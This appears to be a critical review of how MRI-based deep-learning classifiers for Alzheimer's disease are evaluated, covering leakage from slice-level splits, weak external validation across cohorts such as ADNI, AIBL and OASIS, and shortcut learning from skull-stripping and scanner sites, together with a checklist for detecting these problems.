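Shrinking the sample lowered accuracy when Yagis and colleagues split the data by person, but not when they split it by slice. With the split by person, cutting the OASIS group from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy from about 67% to about 55%, because the networks had less to learn from. With the split by slice, accuracy stayed at 99% for ResNet-18 and rose to 99% for both versions of VGG16. A team with very few patients could therefore report higher accuracy than a team with many, simply because it split by slice. This may partly explain why reported accuracy in brain imaging tends to fall as samples grow,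 a pattern Varoquaux found across several reviews.

The size of the gap depends on the networks as well as on the split. The networks Yagis and colleagues used overfitted badly. ResNet-18 classified every training slice correctly, but its accuracy on new people was 69%. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better control of overfitting might have raised the scores for the split by person and narrowed the gap. Wen and colleagues had more people to train on, and the gap in their cross-validation was 21 points, compared with about 30 for ResNet-18 on OASIS.

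### Recognising the person

For the row with random labels, Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 OASIS participants a random diagnosis and applied it to all of that person's slices, so the images held no information about the labels. The networks scored about 50%, as expected, when the data were split by person, but between 93.7% and 95.9% when the data were split by slice, because they could recognize slices from people they had seen in training.

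A network can reach 95% on meaningless labels by recognizing whose brain a slice comes from, but not by finding signs of disease. Two slices from the same head share the shape of the skull, the outline of the ventricles and the pattern of folds in the cortex, all of which differ from person to person. During training, the network learns which brains carry which label. When a test slice resembles one of those brains, the network gives it that brain's label, which is nearly always right because all of a person's slices have the same label. To fit the training labels, the network needs only enough individual detail to tell a few dozen or a few hundred heads apart, not an explicit list of identities.

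Memorised detail raises the test score when the data are split by slice, because slices from the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. Splitting by person makes that detail useless on the test set, so the problem shows up in the test score.

The Parkinson's results are a natural version of the same test. The networks could not distinguish newly diagnosed patients from controls when the data were split by person, scoring between 43% and 54%, but they scored 93% to 98% when the data were split by slice. A team that had only the slice-split scores would have wrongly reported a nearly perfect MRI test for early Parkinson's disease.

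The network's ability to recognize individuals also explains why repeat scans are a risk in 3D studies. A whole brain contains more individual detail than a slice, and a healthy person's anatomy changes little from year to year. Bäckström and colleagues found a smaller effect of 8 points, but their network already scored about 90% when they split the data by person, which left little room to rise.

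### A score can be reproducible and still be wrong

Rerunning published code, a common check on a result, does not necessarily detect leakage. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues reran three models with open-source code, using the original papers' image preparation and proportions of training and test data. They also trained each model on one cohort and tested it on another. All figures are accuracies for distinguishing AD from CN.

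| Model | Published | Rerun | Trained on ADNI, tested on OASIS | Trained on OASIS, tested on ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2D slices | 99.14% | 97.96% | 66.87% | 67.96% |
| Mehmood and colleagues, 2D slices | 98.73% | 74.19% | 78.33% | 64% |
| Tomassini and colleagues, whole 3D scan | 86% | 58% | 50% | 48% |

The published and rerun scores for the first two models are based on ADNI data, and those for the third on ADNI and OASIS data combined. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues concluded that the model by Jain and colleagues was strongly reproducible and took this as evidence of its robustness.

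That model comes from a 2019 paper in *Cognitive Systems Research* that Yagis and colleagues list among studies with clear leakage. They describe its evaluation as a late and wrong split, with slices from 150 people divided 80:20 between training and testing. A rerun that follows the same procedure will reproduce the error along with the score. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues also used an 80:20 split for this model, but do not state whether they divided people or slices.

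Their other results suggest that they split the data by slice rather than by person. Their model scored 95.78% when they trained and tested it within OASIS, which makes the result comparable with the OASIS experiments by Yagis and colleagues, who also used VGG16. The Yagis models scored 66% when the data were split by person and 94% to 97% when split by slice. The two teams prepared the images differently and may have selected different participants, but those differences would hardly add 30 points.

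When the network was tested on another cohort, its accuracy fell by 31 points to 67%. It could no longer benefit from recognising people whose scans it had seen in training, except for any volunteers who had joined both studies. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because differences in scanners and diagnostic rules between ADNI and OASIS could also lower the accuracy of a properly evaluated network.

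The score of the model by Mehmood and colleagues fell by more than 24 points, to 74%, on the rerun. Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues attribute the drop to experimental conditions that the original paper did not disclose. But 74% is typical of slice networks when developers split the data by person, and the model did no worse on OASIS. Its rerun score may therefore be more believable than the other slice model's score, even though that one was reproduced.

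### Slice datasets and the word "leakage-free" in 2026

Some developers work only with slices that someone else has extracted from the original scans, converted to ordinary image files and posted on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. These collections often lack the information needed to split the data by person.

Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN*, compared one such collection with its source. From the original OASIS-1 release, they took the 235 people who had a Clinical Dementia Rating, 135 rated 0 and 100 rated higher. They trained a 3D network on each person's scan together with maps of grey matter, white matter and fluid. They used five-fold cross-validation, kept each person in one fold, and afterwards confirmed that nobody appeared in both the training and the held-out data. Accuracy was 72.3%, compared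 with 57% for labelling everyone healthy, and the AUC was 0.778. Across the folds, each with about 47 people, accuracy ranged from 64% to 77%.

The Kaggle version of OASIS-1 has 86,437 slices, which Sifat and colleagues traced to 366 people through the slice captions. A 2D network scored 99.19% when the data was split by slice, but 79.25% (42 of the 53 people in the test set) when it was split by person. The second score is higher than the 3D result, but labeling everyone non-demented would have been right for about 41 of the 53, since 285 of the 366 people (78%) are in that class.

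The labels in the Kaggle version had also changed. Only 135 people in OASIS-1 have a rating of 0, so at least 150 of the 285 "non-demented" people in the Kaggle version have no rating. Sifat and colleagues suspect that whoever built that version treated unrated participants as healthy. OASIS-1 accepted adults from the age of 18, so many of the extra controls may be young. A network could then separate them from elderly patients by age alone, even if the data were split by person.

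Two other papers from 2026 describe their evaluations as leakage-free and use Kaggle-style slice data without reliable identities. They are examples, and they do not show how common the practice is. Adeyemi (2026), in *ADD-Net+*, set out to correct a late split in an earlier network called ADD-Net. The dataset has 6,400 slices in four classes, from non-demented to moderately demented, with only 64 in the last class. To balance the classes, the developers of ADD-Net had created synthetic images. Their method takes an image x, finds a similar image x′ of the same class and blends the two:

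x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

According to Adeyemi, they added the blended slices before dividing the collection, so a blend could be in the test set while the slices it was made from were in the training set. The published accuracy was 98.63%, compared with 66.1% without the balancing step. Adeyemi divided the slices first, made blends only from the training slices, and reported an accuracy of 89.69%.

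Adeyemi balanced the data after splitting it, which prevents leakage from balancing. However, the dataset has no patient identifiers, so Adeyemi had to split it by image, and images from the same patient could end up in both the training and test sets. The paper lists the image-level split among its limitations. In its comparison with other studies, "leak-free" means only that the balancing came after the split.

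The dataset probably consists of 32 slices from each of 200 OASIS-1 participants. Its very mild, mild and moderate dementia classes have 2,240, 896 and 64 slices, exactly 32 for each of the 70, 28 and 2 people Sifat and colleagues counted in those groups in OASIS-1. The slices also measure 176 by 208 pixels, as do horizontal slices from the prepared OASIS-1 scans that Yagis and colleagues used. If the dataset was built this way, all 64 images of moderate dementia show just two people. ADD-Net+ classified all ten of its moderate test images correctly, but about 45 other slices of the same two brains would have been in its training set.

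The same doubt applies to the paper's largest finding, that changing the training method (a different optimiser, a varying learning rate and softened labels) raised accuracy from 55.6% to 89.7% with the same split. The change could have taught the network more about dementia or made it better at recognising 200 people, and test accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations when the data are split by image.

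Alsalem, Elbashir and colleagues (2026), in *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI*, report an accuracy of 98.97% from what they call leakage-free cross-validation. They describe the slices as organised by subject in their methods section, but say in their results section that they could not compute per-patient results because the dataset has no subject grouping. They guarantee only that they split the images before augmenting them.

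That order does not help if the downloaded files already include augmented copies, and Alsalem and colleagues note that the repository contains some. Their four classes have 12,800, 11,200, 9,856 and 6,528 images, exactly 4, 5, 11 and 102 times the class sizes in Adeyemi's dataset. This suggests that all 40,384 files derive from the same 6,400 slices. If so, a held-out image of moderate dementia would have about 80 versions of the same slice in the training set. Alsalem and colleagues also tested a plain ResNet-18, which scored 99.35%, slightly more than their own design. The same kind of network had scored 1.00 when Wen and colleagues scattered slices on purpose and 0.75 on new people from ADNI.

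### A procedure for checking

Most of these errors take little effort to find before publication. The order of the checks matters because the later ones test whether the earlier ones worked.

1. Split by person before doing anything else. Every visit, slice, patch and altered copy of a person goes to the same side. Only then should the developer select features, balance the classes or pretrain. A short script can compare the lists of identities on each side, as Sifat and colleagues did. Weights borrowed from another task need the same comparison, against the people who trained the original network. If a dataset has no identities, the developer can try to recover them from file names or go back to the original release. If neither works, the data cannot show how accurate a network is on new people.

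2. Search for duplicates that the identities miss. Two different codes may belong to one person, as in the overlaps between OASIS releases and between ADNI and NACC. File checksums catch exact copies but miss an image that someone has rotated or saved again. A more thorough method is to align all scans, shrink them and measure the similarity of each test scan to each training scan. Known repeat scans of one person show how similar two scans of the same head usually are. Any pair across the split that is about as similar needs a closer look.

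3. Repeat the whole procedure with random labels. The labels must go to people, as they did in the experiment by Yagis and colleagues. If the developer shuffles labels slice by slice, recognising a person no longer predicts the label, and a leaky split will pass the test. The repeat must also include feature selection, pretraining with labels and the choice of the final model, since any of these can let test labels through. For two equal classes and 200 people, an accuracy between about 43% and 57% is compatible with chance. Several reshuffles give a more precise answer than one.

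4. Test the program on artificial data with a known answer. Wen and colleagues took one OASIS scan, made many "people" from it by adding random noise and assigned them to the two classes at random. No method should be able to separate these classes, and all their pipelines scored 0.50. They also made data that any working method should separate, by darkening the left half of the brain in one class and the right half in the other, and all their pipelines scored 1.00. The inseparable data can expose a program that passes the label to the network by accident. They are less suited to finding a split by slice, because the artificial people all share one anatomy and the network has little to recognise them by. The random-label test on real scans is the better check for that.

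5. Lock the test set. Wen and colleagues set aside 100 people with AD and 100 CN people from ADNI at the start. They chose their designs by cross-validation on the rest and left the test sets untouched until the end of peer review, so even changes that reviewers requested could not be tuned to the test participants. Yagis and colleagues recommend going further and having networks assessed blind in open challenges, on external data. A team that keeps its own test set should record each time it uses it. If it changes the network after seeing the result, it needs new people for the next test.

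## Tests on cohorts the model has not seen

A locked test set from ADNI shows how a classifier performs on other ADNI volunteers. External validation tests the finished classifier on people from a different study or hospital. When separating AD from CN, the same network can lose no balanced accuracy in one new cohort and 17 points in another. When predicting which people with MCI will develop dementia, some networks have dropped to chance-level performance.

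### What makes an external test sound

The developer has to freeze the network's weights, the software that prepares the images and the cut-off above which a score counts as AD before receiving any scans from the new cohort. Retraining the network on some of the new people, or picking the cut-off that works best on them, turns the new cohort into training data.

An external test must also use people who were not in the training data, which requires checking for overlap because ADNI shares volunteers with NACC and the OASIS releases share participants with each other. In *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification*, Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026) trained a network on the Kaggle collection of 6,400 slices and described OASIS as an independent source for their external test. The Kaggle slices probably came from OASIS-1, so unless the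 team tested on a release with different participants, some people may be in both the training set and the external test.

A reader needs to know how the members of each cohort were labelled and how old and how ill each group was. Researchers should also count the scans that their software could not process, because a clinic would still have to diagnose those patients.

Some researchers describe tests within ADNI as external validation or evidence of generalisability, but these tests are easier and provide little evidence of how a model performs on other cohorts. *TriFusion-ADFormer*, which combines scans with cognitive scores, reports that three-fold cross-validation confirmed its generalisability, although all its participants came from ADNI. The systematic review *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis* classifies one study's test as external, although the study trained its model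 on ADNI's first phase and tested it on the second.

Leaving out one site is a harder test, in which the developer trains on all but one of the hospitals in a study and tests on the remaining one. The machine and the staff change, but the scanning protocol and the labelling rules stay the same. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues compared this kind of test with a test on new cohorts in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (2026). Their 3D networks predicted sex and age, whose labels nobody disputes, rather than AD. The team trained them on 34,918 people from three centres of UK Biobank, a large British health study, and left out a fourth centre with 12,472 people. All four centres used the same model of scanner.

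At the left-out centre, the best network had an AUC of 1.00 for sex, and its age estimates were off by 2.7 years on average. In three other cohorts of 108 to 319 people, its AUC for sex was 0.85 to 0.91 and its average age error was 5.0 to 5.8 years. A Swin Transformer also had an AUC of 1.00 for sex at the left-out centre, but only 0.67 in one of the new cohorts. Testing on the left-out centre therefore did not show that one design would transfer much worse than the other. Part of the drop in performance may come from image preparation, since Juglan and colleagues used UK Biobank's own processed scans but prepared the other cohorts with different software.

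### Three test sets for the same networks

Wen and colleagues trained every model on ADNI and tested it unchanged on 200 held-back ADNI participants, 505 people from AIBL (76 with AD) and 154 from OASIS (78 with AD). AIBL recruits and scans people much as ADNI does, while OASIS differs in recruitment, scans and labels. The table gives balanced accuracy for the version of each model that did best in cross-validation or, where two versions tied, for the one also trained on repeat scans.

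| Model | AD against CN: ADNI | AIBL | OASIS | Stable against progressive MCI: ADNI | AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain 3D network | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Hippocampal 3D network | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 36 voting 3D networks | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Slice network | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | not tested | not tested |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

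For AD against CN, the whole-brain network performed as well on AIBL as before but dropped 17 points on OASIS, far more than chance would explain in a sample of 154 people. The other models dropped 11 to 20 points on OASIS. The support vector machine dropped 18, so the problem was not specific to deep learning. The support vector machine also did at least as well as the whole-brain network on every test set.

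The AIBL result may slightly overstate how well a network generalizes. AIBL's patients averaged 20.6 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, against 23.2 in ADNI, so their disease was more advanced and probably easier to see on a scan. A network could therefore have matched its ADNI score on AIBL even if it was somewhat worse at reading unfamiliar scans.

Predicting progression went much worse. The whole-brain network fell from 0.73 on ADNI to 0.50 on AIBL, which is no better than guessing. But this AIBL test included only 33 people, 13 stable and 20 progressive. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.67 around the AIBL score, which excludes the ADNI score but leaves the size of the drop very uncertain. The scores are also unstable. On the same 33 people, the 36 voting networks scored 0.44 when trained with repeat scans and 0.64 when trained without them.

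Wen and colleagues suspect that age contributed. AIBL's MCI participants were 77 to 78 years old on average, about four years older than those in ADNI, whereas the AD and CN groups had similar ages in both cohorts. Brains also shrink in normal ageing, so the brain of an older person with stable MCI may look like that of a younger person who is about to decline.

### From ADNI to Dutch memory clinics

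In *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021) trained a 3D CNN and a linear support vector machine on scans of 336 AD patients and 520 controls from ADNI. They then applied both, without retraining, to memory-clinic patients from a biobank that eight Dutch university medical centres run together. These patients are closer than ADNI participants to the people on whom a doctor might use a classifier. Their scans came from machines by three manufacturers, at two field strengths and with many different settings.

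The Dutch comparison group was 138 people with subjective cognitive decline rather than healthy volunteers. They had come to a clinic worried about their memory but did not have MCI or dementia. The table shows AUCs with 95% intervals for the versions that used grey-matter maps, which worked better than lightly processed scans for distinguishing AD from controls.

| Task and number of Dutch patients | Model | ADNI | Dutch cohort |
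|---|---|---|---|
| AD against controls (199 and 138) | CNN | 0.933 (0.918–0.948) | 0.876 (0.836–0.913) |
| | Support vector machine | 0.940 (0.924–0.955) | 0.896 (0.855–0.932) |
| Progressive against stable MCI (48 and 91) | CNN | 0.742 (0.709–0.776) | 0.702 (0.624–0.786) |
| | Support vector machine | 0.756 (0.720–0.788) | 0.665 (0.576–0.760) |

Bron and colleagues conclude that the classifiers generalised well, with only a minor drop in performance. For AD, the AUC fell by four to six points. The drop in accuracy was clearer, as the intervals for the two cohorts did not overlap. This may be because the cut-off from ADNI suited the Dutch scans less well.

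The age gap between patients and controls in the Dutch cohort may have hidden a larger drop in performance. Patients there averaged 73.1 years and controls 63.2, while in ADNI the averages were 74.9 and 74.2. If ages are roughly normally distributed, a classifier given only a person's age would have an AUC of about 0.76 in the Dutch cohort and 0.53 in ADNI. The classifiers were not given ages, but age can be estimated fairly well from a brain scan, as Juglan and colleagues found. Bron and colleagues corrected their maps for head size but describe no correction for age. The AUC of 0.88 in the Dutch cohort is therefore less impressive than it would be if the controls were as old as the patients.

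The MCI labels differ too. In ADNI, progression meant developing AD within three years. The Dutch patients had between six months and five years of follow-up, and the team used their last diagnosis. Some people who counted as stable may have left the study before they declined. ADNI also admits only MCI patients with memory loss, while the Dutch clinics included a broader group. The study shows that the classifiers had a modest ability to predict progression, but these differences and the wide intervals make it unclear whether they lost much of that ability in the Dutch cohort.

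### From a Korean hospital to ADNI

In *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer’s disease* (2022), Song, Yi and colleagues trained a two-dimensional network on scans of 2,765 cognitively normal people and 1,192 with Alzheimer's dementia. All the scans came from Samsung Medical Center in Seoul and were made on one type of Philips machine. The network uses three horizontal slices through the hippocampus, so its results are weak evidence about whole-brain designs. The external data came from ADNI (739 people) and three Korean cohorts (125, 234 and 139 people), with machines from three manufacturers.

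The team built five versions of the network, adding one change at a time, such as encoding each slice separately or normalising the contrast of each image inside the network. In cross-validation on the Samsung data, the full version had an AUC of 0.987. Successive versions differed by less than one point, so a developer with only these results might have thought the changes unimportant. On ADNI, the plain version had an AUC of 0.827 and the full version 0.940.

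Two features of the design weaken this result a little. The team compared the versions on the same external cohorts it used to report their performance, though it published results for all five. It also chose the cut-off that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but the paper does not say which data it used to do so. If it used the external cohorts, the reported ADNI accuracy of 87.6% is too high, but the AUC is unaffected because it does not depend on a cut-off.

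Song and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the scanner from differences between people. Ten volunteers each had two scans, about 300 days apart on average, one on a 3-tesla Philips machine and the other on a 1.5-tesla GE machine at a different centre. A perfect classifier would give nearly the same score to both scans of a person. The gap between the two scores shrank with successive changes to the network. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but this design removes differences in recruitment and does not use diagnostic labels.

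Hospitals often take faster scans with thick slices, so the team imitated such scans by discarding most of the slices in each scan. On the thinned ADNI scans, the AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.875. In one Korean cohort, the preparation software failed on 67 of the 69 thinned scans from cognitively normal people. The team excluded these scans, so its accuracy figures don't reflect the failures.

### A scan alone or a scan with a memory test

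Qiu, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development and validation of an interpretable deep learning framework for Alzheimer’s disease*, report some of the highest external results in the field. They used data from 417 people in ADNI, three fifths to train the model and one fifth each to choose and test it, and repeated this five times. A 3D network first estimated the probability of AD at every point in the brain. A small second network then turned the estimates at 200 chosen points into a diagnosis.

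They tested the result on AIBL, NACC and the Framingham Heart Study, which follows residents of a community instead of recruiting people for dementia research. The AUCs in their abstract are for a model that also received each person's age, sex and Mini-Mental State Examination score. The remaining columns below are for the model that used only the scan, and balanced accuracy is calculated from the other figures.

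| Cohort | AD and CN | AUC with age, sex and memory test | Scan only: sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, held back | a fifth of 188 and 229 | 0.996 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIBL | 62 and 320 | 0.974 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Framingham | 29 and 73 | 0.876 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| NACC | 209 and 356 | 0.954 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

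The memory test accounts for much of the high AUCs. A model given age, sex and the test score but no scan was 95.7% accurate on ADNI, and adding the scan raised this to 96.8%. On NACC, adding the scan did not improve accuracy (85.4% without it, 85.2% with it). The comparison is also partly circular, because Qiu and colleagues note that the test score was a key element in the criteria of ADNI, AIBL and NACC, so a model given the score is using information that helped define the groups. In the Framingham data, where the score was not a key element, a model given only the scan did better than the model without a scan (balanced accuracy 0.81 against 0.68).

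When the network used only the MRI scan, AIBL had the highest accuracy of the four cohorts but the lowest balanced accuracy. In AIBL, 84% of the sample was healthy, and the network missed four in ten patients.

Compared with ADNI, the network classified too few people as ill in AIBL and too many in Framingham, where the median age was 81 for patients and 73 for controls. Because these errors went in opposite directions, no single change to the cut-off would have corrected both.

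Qiu and colleagues take the consistency across cohorts as a sign of strong generalisability, but they had made the cohorts more alike. They applied ADNI's entry rules to every cohort where possible, used only 1.5-tesla scans, and excluded people with mixed dementia, other dementias, stroke or severe depression. When automatic alignment failed, mostly on Framingham scans, they did it by hand. They don't report checking whether anyone had enrolled in both ADNI and NACC.

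### Why the results differ

Similar recruitment best predicted a good external result in these studies. The networks stayed accurate when the new cohort had entry rules like ADNI's, or when researchers used such rules to select people from it. Such results are useful evidence that a network has learned more than the individual anatomy of its training participants. They do not show how the network would perform on unselected patients, and hospital archives are a much harder test.

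Severity matters because advanced atrophy is easier to see. Among the people with AD in Wen and colleagues' samples, 41% in AIBL had a Clinical Dementia Rating of only 0.5 (very mild), compared with 48% in ADNI and 72% in OASIS. The whole-brain network scored lower on cohorts with a larger share of very mild cases, although three cohorts are too few to establish a trend. Age probably helped the classifiers in the Dutch AD test, where controls were much younger than patients, but may have hurt them in AIBL's MCI test.

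A model's positive predictions tend to be correct less often in cohorts where the condition is rarer. In *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease dementia assessment*, Qiu, Miller and colleagues (2022) trained a model on scans, clinical records and cognitive tests from NACC, then applied it to 666 people from OASIS. Its sensitivity for MCI was 57% in NACC and 53% in OASIS, while its specificity fell from 89% to 78%. People with MCI made up 24% of the NACC sample but only 4% of the OASIS sample. These figures imply that about 62% of the people the model labelled as MCI in NACC had that diagnosis, compared with about 9% in OASIS. Even with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, the share would have dropped to about 18%.

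That OASIS sample included an MCI category, but the one Wen and colleagues used did not, so "tested on OASIS" can mean two different tasks depending on the release.

A model's score can be stable across cohorts and still be poor. When the same 2022 model had to distinguish AD from other dementias, its AUC was 0.773 in both NACC and OASIS. At the cut-off used, it correctly identified only 19% of people with other dementias in NACC and 13% in OASIS, and classified nearly all the rest as AD. It would therefore have been of little help with a patient whose type of dementia was in doubt.

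Results can differ between models even when the task and the pair of cohorts are the same. In classifying AD against CN, the whole-brain network of Wen and colleagues scored 0.85 on ADNI and 0.86 on AIBL, while the scan-only model from 2020 fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Both AIBL groups had fewer than 80 patients, so chance may account for some of the difference. The image preparation and the networks also differed.

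A claim that a classifier "generalises" is therefore incomplete unless it names the task, the two cohorts and the measure. For AD against CN in cohorts with rules like ADNI's, the evidence suggests a loss of between zero and about seven points. There is no comparable evidence for stable against progressive MCI, where the AIBL test had 33 people, the Dutch test had 139, and performance in both was between chance and modest.

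### Inconsistent labels or a failing model

A developer whose network does badly on a new cohort can argue that the labels differ and the network is fine, and for OASIS this is a serious argument. Suppose the whole-brain network still correctly classified 85% of the healthy people there and 85% of the 22 patients with a rating of 1 or more. A balanced accuracy of 0.68 would then mean that it flagged about 21 of the 56 patients with a rating of 0.5. Many of those 56 would have counted as MCI in ADNI, so a network that learned ADNI's definition of AD could reasonably have left a large share of them unflagged. Wen and colleagues do not break down the errors by severity, so this explanation remains only a possibility.

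The 3D network that Sifat and colleagues trained on OASIS-1 reached an accuracy of 72%, only slightly above what the ADNI network achieved without having seen the cohort. A larger training sample might have raised the 72% figure, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent loss of accuracy on OASIS arises because very mild cases are hard to recognise, whichever cohort a network is trained on. The same caution applies to the 3D network that Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues reran, which failed when transferred between ADNI and OASIS but had done little better on the two cohorts combined.

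Labels cannot explain all of the loss, however. Song and colleagues tested five networks on the same people in ADNI, with the same diagnoses, and the AUC ranged from 0.827 to 0.940. Changing only the network recovered 11 points, so the plain version had lost at least that much for reasons unrelated to the labels. Juglan and colleagues also found large losses in predicting sex and age, which do not depend on diagnostic rules.

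Researchers can separate the two explanations with data that most cohorts already hold:

- They can report sensitivity at each level of the Clinical Dementia Rating. If a network recognises patients rated 1 or higher as well as before and misses only those rated 0.5, different labels or milder disease are the likely cause.
- They can train a second network within the new cohort. If it does much better than the imported one on the same held-back people, the imported network has failed to transfer.
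- They can scan the same people on two machines within a few weeks. The diagnosis will not have changed, so any difference in the scores comes from the scans.

The remedy depends on why the network disagrees with the diagnoses in a new cohort. A network that misreads scans from a new machine needs different training, while one trained on a different definition of AD needs new labels or a new cut-off. A hospital that wants to use the network will count both as errors, because its doctors will compare the output with their own diagnoses, not with ADNI's.

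## Shortcuts and scanner signals, and training methods meant to remove them

A network may misread scans from a new machine because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The make of scanner can be a shortcut, and so can a trace left by the software that prepares the images. A shortcut also works for new people from the same cohort, so good accuracy on their scans does not rule one out. Researchers therefore alter the images and measure how the accuracy changes.

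### Taking out the texture and keeping the outline

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with AD and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They trained the same small 3D network on eight versions of these scans, keeping all of each person's scans in the same split.

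Four versions showed the whole head, and four showed only the brain, with the skull removed by software (skull-stripping). In each set, one version was greyscale and the other three were black and white, with every voxel brighter than a cut-off turned white and the rest black. The cut-offs were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest cut-off, a skull-stripped brain is little more than a silhouette. Raising the cut-off brings out the ventricles and then the area around the hippocampus. All three cut-offs remove the contrast between grey and white matter.

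The team also tested the finished networks on Austrian scans. The table gives average accuracy over repeated training runs.

| Image | Whole head: ADNI | Whole head: Austria | Brain only: ADNI | Brain only: Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71% | 72% | 82% | 73% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 63% | 53% | 78% | 58% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 73% | 52% | 80% | 52% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78% | 70% | 82% | 68% |

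On ADNI, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten points, although it adds no information about the brain. Removing the shades of grey from the stripped scans lowered accuracy by at most four points. Tinauer and colleagues concluded that the networks rely on volume and on the brain outline that skull-stripping creates, and very little on changes within the tissue.

A network can use the brain's outline to predict the diagnosis because AD shrinks the brain, and warping every brain to a common template removes only part of that difference. Skull-stripping then sets everything outside the brain to black, which creates a sharp edge where the tissue ends, and the network's small filters respond strongly to edges. But the position of that edge also depends on the software and the contrast of the scan. The outline therefore combines a real sign of disease with an artifact of image preparation,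 and only relying on the artifact is a shortcut.

The Austrian results suggest that the second part matters. The greyscale network trained on skull-stripped images lost nine points there, while the one trained on whole-head images lost none, so the advantage of skull-stripping disappeared. Tinauer and colleagues found that brain volumes after skull-stripping differed systematically in the Austrian data, and they suspect that this caused the loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the whole-head images showed no such offset, yet the network trained on them at the 27.5% cut-off fell from 73% to 52%. The Austrian patients and controls also came from two separate studies, so differences between those studies could have affected the scores.

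The ADNI comparison has two weaknesses. Each test set held about 300 scans from roughly 54 people, too few to distinguish a four-point drop in accuracy from no drop. Because the team trained a new network for each version, the results show that a network can reach 78% accuracy from silhouettes alone, but not that the greyscale network used the silhouette. A more direct test would give the trained greyscale network the same brains with outlines drawn by different software and check whether its classifications changed.

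### What a heatmap can prove

Tinauer and colleagues used heatmaps to find which parts of the image the greyscale network relied on. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output score. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs that raised it, in proportion to their contribution, until every voxel has a share.

In the skull-stripped networks, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. The greyscale network's heatmaps correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the black-and-white skull-stripped networks, but at only 0.08 to 0.23 with those of the whole-head networks. This supports the idea that the greyscale network also used the outline.

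A heatmap shows which parts of a scan influenced a network's output, but not which features the network used there. The edge of the brain would be highlighted whether the network was measuring shrinkage or responding to how the software had trimmed the tissue. Similarly, a highlighted hippocampus does not prove that a network measures atrophy there. *Interpretability Aware Model Training to Improve Robustness against Out-of-Distribution Magnetic Resonance Images* (Kuijs, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2021) also cites earlier criticism that such maps are hard to reproduce and locate abnormalities poorly. Heatmaps are most useful for exposing faults, such as reliance on areas outside the head, but a plausible map does not show that a network is sound.

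### How a scanner becomes a shortcut

Suppose a study uses two scanners, with 100 people on each. On scanner A, 80 people have AD and 20 are healthy, and on scanner B the numbers are reversed. A network that ignores the brain and labels everyone on scanner A as AD and everyone on scanner B as healthy classifies 160 of the 200 people correctly. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 80%. It will do equally well on new people drawn from the same two groups. At a hospital where half of the people on each scanner have AD, its accuracy is 50%.

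The usual checks for leakage do not detect this shortcut. The network passes a test with a subject-level split because the held-out people were scanned on the same machines in the same proportions. It also passes the random-label test because shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with the scanner, so accuracy falls to chance, as it should. Calculating the AUC separately for each scanner does detect the shortcut. The network gives the same score to everyone scanned on the same machine, so its AUC is 0.50 on scanner A and 0.50 on scanner B, compared with 0.80 when the two are combined.

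ADNI has this kind of imbalance. Tinauer and colleagues list the origin of the 3,269 scans from which they drew their sample. One site supplied 83 scans of people with AD and 24 of healthy people, while another supplied 11 and 122. Four of the 57 sites had only AD scans, and seven had only healthy ones. With these counts, a program using only each scan's site could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.70. That is an upper limit, because the calculation uses the same scans to learn the proportions and to measure accuracy. There were only about three people with AD per site, so much of the imbalance is due to chance and would not recur in people held out for testing. The manufacturer predicts diagnosis much less well than the site does, since the share of AD scans ranged only from 28% on Siemens machines to 38% on GE machines.

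A scanner's magnetic field strength can also be linked to the diagnosis. In the ADNI data that Kuijs and colleagues used, 55% of the 358 scans at 1.5 tesla and 35% of the 247 scans at 3 tesla were of people with AD. A network trained on both sets could reach 59% accuracy from field strength alone, compared with 53% for calling everyone healthy. This shortcut is weak, but it could account for a few percentage points of apparent improvement in accuracy.

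### Whether networks can recognise the source of a scan

A network can use the scanner as a shortcut only if it can recognise it. Glocker, Robinson and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019), using scans of 592 people from two British studies, matched for age and sex. Even after they carefully prepared the scans with standard software, a classifier could identify with very high accuracy which study a scan came from.

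The evidence from Alzheimer's networks is less direct. Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2025), in *Morphology-driven single-domain generalization for cross-cohort Alzheimer's disease detection using 3D MRIs*, trained a plain 3D network on NACC and ran it on scans from NACC, ADNI, AIBL and OASIS-3. They plotted its internal features with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together in a two-dimensional plot. The scans grouped by cohort, even though the network was trained only on NACC and its training did not require it to tell cohorts apart.

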